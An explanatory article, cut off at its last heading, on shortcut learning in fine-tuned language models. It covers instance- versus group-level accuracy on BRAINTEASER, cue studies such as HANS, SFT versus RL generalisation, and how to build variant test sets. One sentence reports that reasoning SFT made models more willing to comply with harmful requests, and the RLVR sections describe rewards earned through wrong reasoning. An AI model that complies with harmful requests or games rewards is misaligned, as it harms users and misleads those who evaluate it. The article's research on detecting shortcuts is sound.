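# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned language models: why instance-level and group-level accuracy diverge on reasoning benchmarks

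## What instance-level and group-level accuracy measure

In shortcut learning, a model reaches correct answers by relying on an accidental pattern in its training data instead of the skill the task requires. This is common in fine-tuned language models, which are trained further on a particular kind of example after general training on text. An ordinary benchmark score often fails to reveal it, because a correct answer earns the same credit whether the model used a shortcut or reasoning. One remedy is to write a set of several versions of each question and give credit only when the model answers all of them correctly. Group-level accuracy is the share of sets that earn this credit, while instance-level accuracy is the share of individual questions the model answers correctly.

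*BRAINTEASER* (2023), by Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues, is a multiple-choice benchmark of lateral-thinking puzzles. One of its riddles illustrates the difference between instance-level and group-level accuracy. In the riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays two days and rides out on Wednesday. This is possible because Wednesday is the name of his horse. The benchmark contains three versions of this riddle, each with four options.

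| Version | Question, shortened | Correct option | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A cowboy rides in on Friday, stays two days, rides out on Wednesday | His horse is named Wednesday | He spends two days in bed; Friday and Saturday are holidays; None of the above |
| Reworded | A cowboy comes in on Friday, stays two days, rides away on Wednesday | The same | The same |
| New scene | A pilot leaves Los Angeles on Tuesday, flies for 48 hours, lands in Tokyo on Tuesday | His airplane is named Tuesday | He flies straight for 24 hours and fast for the rest; There was a week-long holiday; None of the above |

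The reworded question is an answer-preserving variant, which changes the wording but keeps the correct answer. The pilot question has a new setting and a new answer, and keeps only the trick (a weekday that turns out to be a name). Someone who understands the trick should answer all three questions correctly. A model that had only memorized the cowboy riddle from a website would probably answer both cowboy versions correctly and miss the pilot question.

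Suppose a model does exactly that, and answers three more puzzles as follows. The results are invented.

| Puzzle | Original | Reworded | New scene | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy | right | right | wrong | fails |
| Puzzle 2 | right | right | right | passes |
| Puzzle 3 | right | wrong | right | fails |
| Puzzle 4 | wrong | wrong | right | fails |

The model answers 8 of 12 questions correctly, so its instance-level accuracy is 67%. On the original questions alone, it answers 3 of 4 correctly, or 75%. It answers every version correctly for one of the four puzzles, so its group-level accuracy is 25%.

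In general terms, an item is one benchmark question, marked right or wrong on its own, and a group is an original item together with its variants. Take $N$ items in $G$ groups, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{instance-level accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_i, \qquad \text{group-level accuracy}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\prod_{i\in g} c_i .$$

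The product equals 1 only when every item in the group is right. The gap is instance-level accuracy minus group-level accuracy. In the invented example, it is 50 points if instance-level accuracy is measured on the original items and 42 if it is measured on all items, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without knowing which items were used. When all groups have the same make-up, the gap cannot be negative, because every solved group contains a solved original, rewording and new scene, so the group score cannot exceed the accuracy on any one version.

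Papers use different names for instance-level and group-level accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, call a group a bundle or a contrast set and call the group score consistency. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) uses "contrast consistency" for a correct prediction on every element of a set. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, replace the constants in competition mathematics problems with variables and sample up to five versions of each problem. Their "loose" score is the average over the versions, and their "strict" score counts a problem only if the model solves every version. Jiang and colleagues use "instance-based" and "group-based". They also report a score for the original and reworded pair without the new scene, which would be 50% in the table above.

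### The construction of BRAINTEASER

Jiang and colleagues collected over ten thousand puzzles from public riddle websites, removed near-duplicates, corrected typing errors and sorted through the rest by hand. They kept 373. With two variants each, these became 1,119 items: 627 sentence puzzles, like the cowboy's, and 492 word puzzles, which turn on spelling. (What part of London is in France? The letter N.)

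The puzzles are multiple choice because free answers proved hard to write and to grade. In a small trial, people and ChatGPT wrote solutions to 30 of the new-scene puzzles, and expert raters gave the people 2.64 points out of 5 and ChatGPT 2.62.

The wrong options matter in a multiple-choice test because a model can find the answer by eliminating implausible ones. For sentence puzzles, Jiang and colleagues therefore wrote down the premises behind each riddle. The cowboy's riddle has three stated premises (he arrives on Friday, he stays two days, he leaves on Wednesday) and two that the reader supplies from common sense (Wednesday is the third day of the week, and Sunday comes two days after Friday). Together, the five premises are contradictory. The correct answer overwrites the premise that Wednesday is a day. Each distractor overwrites a different premise, so it cannot remove the contradiction.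 For example, one distractor says he spends two days in bed, which changes how he stays in town, and another mentions holidays, which changes the count from Friday to Sunday. COMET, a model that generates commonsense inferences, supplied candidate distractors, and human annotators revised the ones that fitted the story. For word puzzles, the distractors are close in meaning to the answer. In a riddle about cheese "made backwards", for instance, the answer is edam and one distractor is mozzarella.

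Every item includes "None of the above" as an option. Jiang and colleagues made it the correct answer in 6% of the questions by replacing the right answer with another distractor. A system that never chose this option would get only those questions wrong as a result, and on the rest it would choose among three options instead of the nominal four.

The variants were meant to guard against memorisation, because the riddles come from the open web, as does much of the text used to train language models. A rephrasing tool produced the rewordings, GPT-4 drafted the new scenes, and annotators corrected both. Three expert annotators then checked a random sample of 102 examples. On average, they judged that 99% of the original puzzles and answers were valid, and that 100% of the rewordings and 97% of the new scenes kept the original's reasoning. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.948,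 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the items in a group call for the same trick, but the annotators did not judge whether they are equally hard. Jiang and colleagues suspect that many of the new scenes are easier. One original describes a man who shaves every day and still has a long beard, because he is a barber who shaves other people. In its new scene, a man goes to his football team every day and never plays. The answer, that he is the coach, comes to mind at once. So a model may well fail an original and pass its variant, as happens with Puzzle 4 above, and that failure counts the same in the group score as the cowboy model's failure on the pilot.

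### Shortcuts, cues and fine-tuning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. A shortcut's cue is the input feature it relies on.

A standard example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that fine-tuned models tend to predict a contradiction whenever a word such as "never" or "no" appears. The negation word is the cue, and the rule "negation, therefore contradiction" is the shortcut. A careful reader also pays attention to the word "never", but the rule works only as long as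 the test items share the habits of the people who wrote the training items. The paper lists "Clever Hans effect" among the other names for this, after the horse that seemed to perform simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary signals from its handler.

Memorising the answer to one riddle is a different fault from learning a shortcut, which applies to many items, including ones the model has never seen. But both faults can produce identical scores, because either can lead the model to get the original right and the variant wrong.

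Developers fine-tune reasoning models mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) they train a pretrained model on example inputs paired with target outputs; *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (2025) describes it as adapting the model to a task or domain with labelled data. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that each next piece of the target text becomes more probable. As *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) formulates it, the quantity to minimise for one text is

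$$-\sum_{i}\log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to token $x_i$ after the tokens before it.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, an automatic checker tests them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term for a method that replaces a learned reward model with a verification function, such as a comparison with the known answer. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way of training large reasoning models after pretraining.

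In their standard form, SFT sums the loss over separate examples, and RLVR checks one answer to one prompt at a time. Neither gives extra credit for solving the cowboy and pilot items together, so training optimizes for something close to instance-level accuracy.

### Worst-group accuracy and agreement between answers

Worst-group accuracy, one of two other measures with confusingly similar names, is a model's accuracy on the subpopulation of a dataset it handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, computed it on MultiNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. They split the examples into six groups according to which of three labels each had and whether it contained a negation word. The smallest group, in which one sentence implies the other and a negation word is present, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.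 A fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

In worst-group accuracy, a group consists of thousands of unrelated items that share a label and a cue, with no written variants. To compute it, an investigator must already suspect a cue and know which items contain it, but a low score then points to that cue. Group-level accuracy requires variants but no suspected cue, and a low score does not identify what went wrong. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with the negation cue remains a standard test of training methods, for example in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025).

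Other terms overlap too. *DynaMath* (2024), a benchmark of visual mathematics questions, computes "worst-case accuracy" over ten variants of each of 501 seed questions. This is a group-level accuracy, though its name resembles that of Sagawa's measure. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the usual algorithm for RLVR, a "group" is a batch of the model's own answers to one prompt.

Agreement between repeated answers is a separate measure, but it is also often called "consistency", a term that Johnson and Marasović complain is overloaded. To measure it, one can ask a model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and see how often the answers match. This doesn't require an answer key, and agreement can be perfect even when every answer is wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered incorrectly,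 drew 15 more answers to each, and called an error self-consistent when all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that looks for disagreement among a model's answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 on errors where the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model varied on SciQ, and 0.46 on errors where the model consistently gave the same answer. A model that always gave the holiday answer to both wordings of the cowboy riddle would also be completely consistent, but its group-level accuracy on that riddle would be zero. Adding the pilot changes the correct answer, so the model should no longer give the same answer as before.

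### The inference from the gap

*SemEval-2024 Task 9* (Jiang, Ilievski and Ma, 2024) describes a competition based on BRAINTEASER, which three of its four creators organised the year after the benchmark appeared. It was part of SemEval, a series of workshops at which research teams build systems for a common test. The organisers released about four fifths of the puzzles for training and kept the rest for the test, and teams could either fine-tune a model or prompt one. The organisers took the large gap between instance-level and group-level accuracy in the fine-tuned entries as a sign that "short-cut learning still exists among these methods". In their list of unsolved challenges, they wrote without qualification that fine-tuning methods suffer from learning shortcuts.

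A gap between instance-level and group-level accuracy does not by itself show that a model uses a shortcut, even though the variants are designed to distinguish reasoning from shortcuts. One wrong answer fails a whole group, so any system that makes mistakes is likely to show a gap. For example, a system that picks among the four options at random, with no shortcut, will get about 25% of the items and under 2% of the triples. A model can also use a shortcut without showing a gap, if the shortcut's cue gives away the answer in all three versions of a puzzle.

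## How fine-tuning comes to rely on shortcuts

A fine-tuned model tends to learn a shortcut when its training data contain a cue that is easier to use than the intended skill and points to the right answer nearly as often. Cues usually get into the data by accident. People who have to write a false counterpart to a true statement often just insert "not", and programs that generate puzzles can leave regularities that their programmers never noticed. Training changes the model in whatever way reduces the loss fastest, and relying on a cue reduces it quickly. The few items where the cue misleads do little to stop this, because the model can memorise them. If the test items come from the same writers or program, they contain the same cue, so the model's score stays high.

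### A cue that is right nine times out of ten

Suppose a training set has 1,000 questions with two options each, and exactly one option in each question contains a certain cue word. That option is correct in 900 questions and wrong in the other 100. Before training, the model gives each option a probability of one half, so its average loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms).

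Now let the model learn a single number, the weight $w$ it gives to the cue. It chooses the option with the cue word with probability $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, and its average loss is

$$L(w) = -0.9\,\ln \sigma(w) - 0.1\,\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(w)\bigr).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.325 nats, when $\sigma(w) = 0.9$, or log-odds of $w = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Using only one word of the question therefore removes more than half of the model's loss.

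Each of the 900 ordinary questions now has a loss of 0.105 nats and each of the 100 counterexamples a loss of 2.303, so the counterexamples account for about 71% of the remaining loss. Learning the intended rule would bring the training loss close to zero, but so would memorising the answers to the 100 counterexamples, which is easy for a model with many millions of parameters. The training loss therefore doesn't show which one happened.

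The model learns the cue before the rule, even though the rule is always right, because the cue is easier to compute. The presence of a single word is available immediately, whereas the model usually needs many updates to learn to compute the rule from many words. If both were equally easy to compute, training would favour the rule. We can see this by adding a second feature to the calculation, one that marks the option the intended rule selects. When both weights are zero, the slope of the loss is −0.4 for the cue and −0.5 for the rule. Learning the cue first also slows learning of the rule. By the time the cue has its full weight of $\ln 9$, the slope for the rule has shrunk to −0.18, because the model already gives the right answer a probability of 90% on most questions.

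The same model gets very different scores depending on the test:

| Test | Score of the cue-only model |
|---|---|
| New questions from the same source | 90% |
| The same questions, edited so that the answer flips and the cue stays | 10% |
| Originals and edited questions, per item | 50% |
| Originals and edited questions, per pair | 0% |
| Originals and rewordings that keep both the answer and the cue, per pair | 90% |

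The model gives the same answer to an original question and its edited version, so it gets exactly one of the two right and never solves a pair. If the variants only reword the question, it solves 90% of the pairs. The gap between its accuracy on the originals and its group-level accuracy is 90 points with edited variants and zero with reworded ones. Memorising the 100 training counterexamples would not change these figures.

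### Cues that annotators leave

Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task has a claim, a reason and two warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong warrant is that all of them do, which would support the opposite claim.

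Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT on the task's 1,210 training items with 20 random seeds. The best run scored 77%, while people with no training in the task scored about 80%. This surprised Niven and Kao because the items require knowledge that the task does not supply, such as how redirects relate to monopolies.

Niven and Kao looked for cues in the warrants. In 64% of all items, only one of the two warrants contains "not", and that warrant is correct 61% of the time. It is correct 65% of the time in the training set but only 52% in the test set, so "not" alone can't account for BERT's test score. They also found weaker cues in common words such as "is" and "do", and a model can combine many of them.

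Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants without the claim or the reason to see how well a model could do with such cues alone. The model had no argument to judge, but its best run still reached 71%. The best run reached 75% with the reason added and 73% with the claim added instead. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues explain the whole 77%. This sum is rather loose because it uses only the best run of each set-up. The medians fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added.

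Niven and Kao's mirrored test set is better evidence. Since the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, negating the claim makes that warrant correct. They added a negated copy of every item, so each warrant is correct in one copy and wrong in the other, and no word in the warrants predicts the answer. BERT, trained on unmirrored items, averaged 50% on this set and reached 53% at best. Training on mirrored items raised the score above chance, but Niven and Kao attribute the gain to another cue, word combinations across claims and warrants that the training and test items shared.

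McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, instead began with a guess about the shortcut and built a test for it. They worked with MNLI, the natural language inference dataset that Sagawa and colleagues divided by negation words. Their guess was that a model might answer "the first sentence implies the second" whenever all the words of the second appear in the first. This works for "The judge was paid by the actor" followed by "The actor paid the judge". It fails if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". They also considered two narrower rules, which apply when the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete grammatical unit within it. In the MNLI training set, the pairs that fit these rules far outnumber the pairs that break them:

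| The second sentence consists of | Pairs that fit the rule | Pairs that break it | Share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the first | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| An unbroken stretch of the first | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| A complete grammatical unit of the first | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The proportion for the broadest rule is almost the same as in the invented example. The 261 counterexamples are also weaker evidence against the overlap shortcut than they look, because in 133 of them the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with the negation shortcut, without memorising them, and keep using the overlap shortcut for everything else.

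McCoy and colleagues then used templates to generate HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI, scored well on the MNLI test set (84% for BERT). On HANS, they were nearly perfect where the rules work, but most scores were below 10% where the rules fail. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

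Confusing sentences alone would leave a model near 50%, the score expected from guessing, so they don't explain scores this far below it. The HANS sentences are somewhat awkward, and online workers averaged only 76% on them, while expert annotators averaged 97%. But the workers scored about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so their mistakes don't follow the overlap rule.

### Cues that nobody put there

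More careful annotation would prevent many of these cues, but not all. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses program-generated logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("If smart and cautious, sad") and a query ("Alice is sad"), and the model must decide whether the query follows. The adjectives come from a fixed list, and their ordinary meanings don't affect the answer.

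Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's parameters by hand so that successive layers carried out successive steps of deduction. This version solved every puzzle, which shows that BERT is able to represent the correct procedure. They then tried to get BERT to learn it from examples, using two ways to generate puzzles. Rule-priority sampling draws facts and rules at random and works out what follows from them. Label-priority sampling decides first which statements are true and then draws rules that agree. Either method can produce any puzzle in the space, and each dataset had 560,000 of them, split into training and test sets. These are the accuracies for puzzles that need zero, three and six steps of deduction:

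| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

A model that had learned to deduce would perform equally well however the puzzles were generated. Training on a mixture of both kinds of puzzle gave nearly perfect scores on that mixture, but only 55.2% on six-step puzzles from a slightly altered version of label-priority sampling.

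One of the cues is the number of rules. Adding a rule to a puzzle can make more statements provable but never fewer, so puzzles with many rules more often have the answer "true". The answer is "true" for 92.7% of the rule-priority puzzles with 80 rules, compared with 49.9% of those with 38 rules. This correlation comes from the logic itself rather than from anything an annotator or programmer did.

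Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used this cue by discarding puzzles until "true" and "false" were equally common for every number of rules up to 80. On six-step puzzles, the model trained on ordinary rule-priority puzzles scored 88.3% on the balanced set, down from 95.5% on the ordinary one. A model trained on balanced puzzles scored 68.1% on label-priority puzzles, compared with 57.3% for the ordinary model. Removing the cue recovered about 11 of the 38 points the ordinary model lost on label-priority puzzles.

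Other cues, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules, probably explain some of the rest, but removing them all would require generating far more puzzles than are kept. Balancing one cue took ten times as many generated puzzles as the final dataset contained. For one combination of three features, the answer was "true" 99.1% of the time, and balancing it would take at least 56 times as many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it isn't feasible to remove every such feature from the training data. Their experiments don't show how much it would help to let a model write out its steps, since BERT had to answer in a single pass.

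### Which features a model learns

In the invented example, the model's choice between cue and rule depended on how easily it could compute each one and on how many counterexamples it saw. McCoy and colleagues have some evidence on both points. SPINN, one of the three older models they tested, receives a grammatical parse along with each sentence. It had the same MNLI training as the other two but did markedly better on HANS pairs where the second sentence is a stretch of words or a grammatical unit from the first. A parse makes grammatical structure easier to use, so we would expect this result if ease of computation matters.

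However, a model may not use the information it has. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require distinguishing subjects from objects, but after fine-tuning on MNLI it still got 0% on the pairs with subject and object swapped. McCoy and colleagues infer that training on MNLI did too little to make BERT use this information.

Adding counterexamples to the training data can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs of the HANS type to the training set, about 8% of MNLI's size, none of which appeared in the test. BERT then scored very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. This could mean only that BERT had learned the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some categories of sentence held back. BERT handled some of the unseen categories well, including sentences that open with adverbs such as "certainly"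 and "probably". But it got 0% on passive sentences whose correct answer was "implies". The added data contained many passives with the opposite answer, and McCoy and colleagues suspect that BERT learned a new shortcut from them, answering "does not imply" for every passive.

Model size matters as well, and some of the older failures have disappeared. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected the pairs of training and test sets used in 177 publications from 2020 to 2022. They kept 101 pairs and fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets. For 14 pairs, at least one model scored over 90% on the ordinary test set and lost no more than 3 points on a test set from another source. A small model was often enough. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers can learn little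 more about robustness from these pairs.

This is good evidence that not every published failure of BERT is a permanent feature of fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that the models stopped using shortcuts, because both test sets can contain the same cue, for example if similar annotators wrote them. Models still did worse on tests designed to make the cue misleading. On ANLI, an inference dataset whose writers tried to fool existing models, the best accuracy on the third and hardest part was 49.6%. On HANS, the best scores were 70.3% for the stretch rule and 71.2% for the grammatical-unit rule, where always answering "implies" would give 50%. The same table reports a best score of 98.9% for both the word-overlap pairs and HANS as a whole, but the overall score is impossible if the two lower figures are right.

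Gupta and colleagues also tested basic abilities, such as handling negation and synonyms. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score, and on some tests a larger model did worse. On contrast sets, an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model solved whole groups much less often than the original items. Better data helped in a way that size had not. A model of the same size, fine-tuned on the higher-quality inference dataset WANLI, scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test but showed no serious drop on any part of HANS.

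### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise?

The models in these experiments mostly choose a label or a short answer. Reasoning models write out their solutions, and their developers often use reinforcement learning after SFT. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on two tasks whose rules changed between training and test. In one task, the model combines the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt gave the values each time. In the other task, the model navigates city streets, using compass directions in training and directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

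The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B from Meta. Its accuracy under the changed rules, with text input, was as follows (for navigation, this is the share of individual steps that were correct):

| Task | Starting point | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The contrast between SFT and RL is striking in navigation, but RL's gain on the card task is only 3.5 points. The RL runs also started from a model already trained with SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of its answers, so the experiment compares SFT with SFT followed by RL.

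In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the failure to one shortcut. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on the card game and on Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", but some test prompts renamed them, for instance as the numbers 1 to 4. After SFT on answers without reasoning, Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles with the original move names and none with the new ones.

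This could mean that Qwen had memorised the puzzles, or that it could still solve them but was ignoring the new names. To find out, Lin and colleagues built a fake version of the game in which the prompt specifies numbers but the scoring program accepts only the old words. Qwen scored 93%, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction. The instruction had been the same in every training example, so ignoring it had never led to a wrong answer. In terms of the invented example, the cue agreed with the answer in all 1,000 cases.

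The remedy was to use random words for the four moves in each training example and explain them in the prompt. Qwen then solved between 84% and 92% of the puzzles with renamed moves and none in the fake version, while its score on ordinary puzzles fell from 98% to 91%. The RL-trained Qwen solved between 55% and 76% of the renamed puzzles. In the card game, Llama behaved as it did in Sokoban, scoring 0% when the face cards counted as 5 and 68% in the fake version. But Qwen scored 23% and 1%, so ignoring the instruction can't be the main reason for its failures there.

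Varying the instructions didn't help with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, Qwen's score fell from 19% to 9%. It rose to 40% when the training examples had both varied instructions and written-out reasoning, compared with 10% for RL. Lin and colleagues argue from these scores that SFT can match RL with the right data. However, the written-out reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had trained with RL on the same tasks. The result shows that SFT can transfer what one model learned through RL to another, but it doesn't show that RL is unnecessary.

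In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) also attribute much of the difference to the data and the length of training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, its mathematics scores had improved a lot, while its scores in other subjects had risen little or fallen, much as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming benchmark. Training on NuminaMath, which has lower-quality solutions, cut the programming score to 20.4%. Smaller models trained on the better solutions gave long answers but improved little, which suggests that they had copied the look of careful reasoning. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful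 requests.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that RL generates many attempts during training, so a typical comparison gives SFT less to learn from. When they matched the total number of attempts, SFT generalised as well as RL, and with solutions from a mixture of sources it did better. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that take images and text, accepts that RL has the advantage but also looks for the cause in the data, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples.

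Together, these papers make it doubtful that SFT memorises by nature. They are less informative about shortcuts, because most measure whether training in one subject helps in another. A model can improve at science after training on mathematics and still ignore an instruction that never varied during training. The fake Sokoban game tests for a shortcut directly, but the study covers only two games and small models from 2024.

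### Shortcuts under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own opening for shortcuts, since the checker usually looks only at the final answer. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) writes the share of attempts that earn an undeserved reward as

$$\Pr(\text{right option}\mid\text{wrong reasoning})\times\Pr(\text{wrong reasoning}).$$

If a model reasons wrongly on 40% of its attempts at a four-option question and then effectively guesses, 10% of all its attempts earn a reward despite bad reasoning. If it can rule out one implausible option before guessing, the share rises to about 13%, and training makes that way of answering more likely.

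An ordinary test set may not show whether a fine-tuned model relies on shortcuts. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the training problems of MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, and another on the test problems themselves. The first copy scored 74.04% on the test problems and the second 74.00%. With SFT, a copy trained on worked solutions to the training problems scored 42.0%, and a copy trained on the test problems scored 64.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that testing on unseen problems no longer reveals much about how well an RL-trained model generalises. A more modest reading is that RL may have added only a little, and nothing specific to particular problems, since the model scored 68.8% before any of this training. Both SFT copies scored lower than the original model, which makes them a poor standard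 of comparison.

Chen and colleagues also rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer held, for example by changing the order of arithmetic operations. The RL-trained model's accuracy was 74.8% on standard problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. In one case it used the normal order of operations although the problem stated a different one, which closely resembles the ignored instruction in Sokoban. But this test compares two sets of problems, not the model before and after RL, so the model may well have learned to favor the familiar rule in pretraining. In another test, the trained models did worse than the untrained ones on the problems least like their training data, but the difference was only three problems out of 80 for a small model and two for a larger one, which is too few to rely on.

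Some gains from RLVR do not depend on whether the rewarded answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

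One explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that Qwen's score drops sharply when the questions are put in its official chat format. Most of the apparent gain from RL came from recovering that drop. On this account, random rewards helped the model recall answers it had memorised in pretraining.

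Others attribute the gain to the training algorithm, which limits how far one update can change the model. This limit, called clipping, may favour responses that the model already prefers, which for Qwen include solutions written like computer code. A third group of researchers argues that this effect is too small to explain the gain, and that stronger models outside the Qwen family improve as well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

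*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a result that is hard to explain by memorised answers alone. A version of OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens without the instruction had a sharply different outcome. The training prompts contained no problems whose solutions the model could have rehearsed, so the paper's explanation is that the model could already do the task and that some of the random updates made the ability easier to use. Unlike a memorised answer, such an ability should still work when a problem's numbers change.

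## Building a test set of groups

A group of questions can expose a shortcut only if the cue is missing or misleading in at least one of them. The invented model that always followed one cue word solved 90% of its pairs when the variants were rewordings, and none when they were edits that flipped the answer. What a group-level score can reveal therefore depends mostly on which variants the designer writes. The work has five steps:

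1. Name the cue that a model might be using.
2. Write variants in which following the cue leads to a wrong answer.
3. Check that each variant has a correct answer key, calls for the same reasoning and is about as hard as the original.
4. Keep the test groups, and questions that closely resemble them, out of the training data.
5. Replace the questions once they start to appear in training data.

### Breaking a suspected cue

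The reading comprehension dataset DROP shows how the first two steps fit together. Its questions ask about numbers and events in a paragraph. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues list habits of the crowd workers who wrote the questions. The most frequent answer to a "How many" question is 2, and questions about the order of two events usually follow the order of the paragraph. A model could therefore do well on the event-order questions by picking whichever event comes first in the text.

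To break this cue, Gardner and colleagues swapped the two events in the question, swapped them in the passage, or exchanged their dates. These edits test slightly different shortcuts. A model that picks the event named first in the question will fail when the two events swap places in the question, but a model that picks the event named first in the passage will still answer correctly. The second model fails only when the passage or the dates change.

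Designers often don't know which cue to suspect, but they can write several kinds of variant and label each one with what it changes. They can then compare scores across types of change. On DROP, a fine-tuned model had an F1 score (a measure that gives partial credit) of 47.3 on questions with reordered events and 67.5 on questions with an added reasoning step. The added step should make a question harder, so extra difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason the model did worse on reordered events.

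Most variants belong to one of four kinds:

| Kind of variant | Example | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The cowboy "comes in" instead of "rides in" | Reliance on the exact wording | A memorised answer, or a cue that survives the rewording |
| Small edit that changes the answer | "Two dogs" becomes "three dogs" in a sentence about a picture | A cue that stays in place while the answer changes | A cue that changes along with the answer |
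| Same reasoning in a new setting | The cowboy's horse becomes the pilot's airplane | A memorised answer, or a cue tied to the topic | A cue in the format or the answer options |
| Template with new numbers | The 1s in an area problem become 2s | A memorised numerical answer | A memorised formula, or an answer that is the same for all numbers |

### Rewordings

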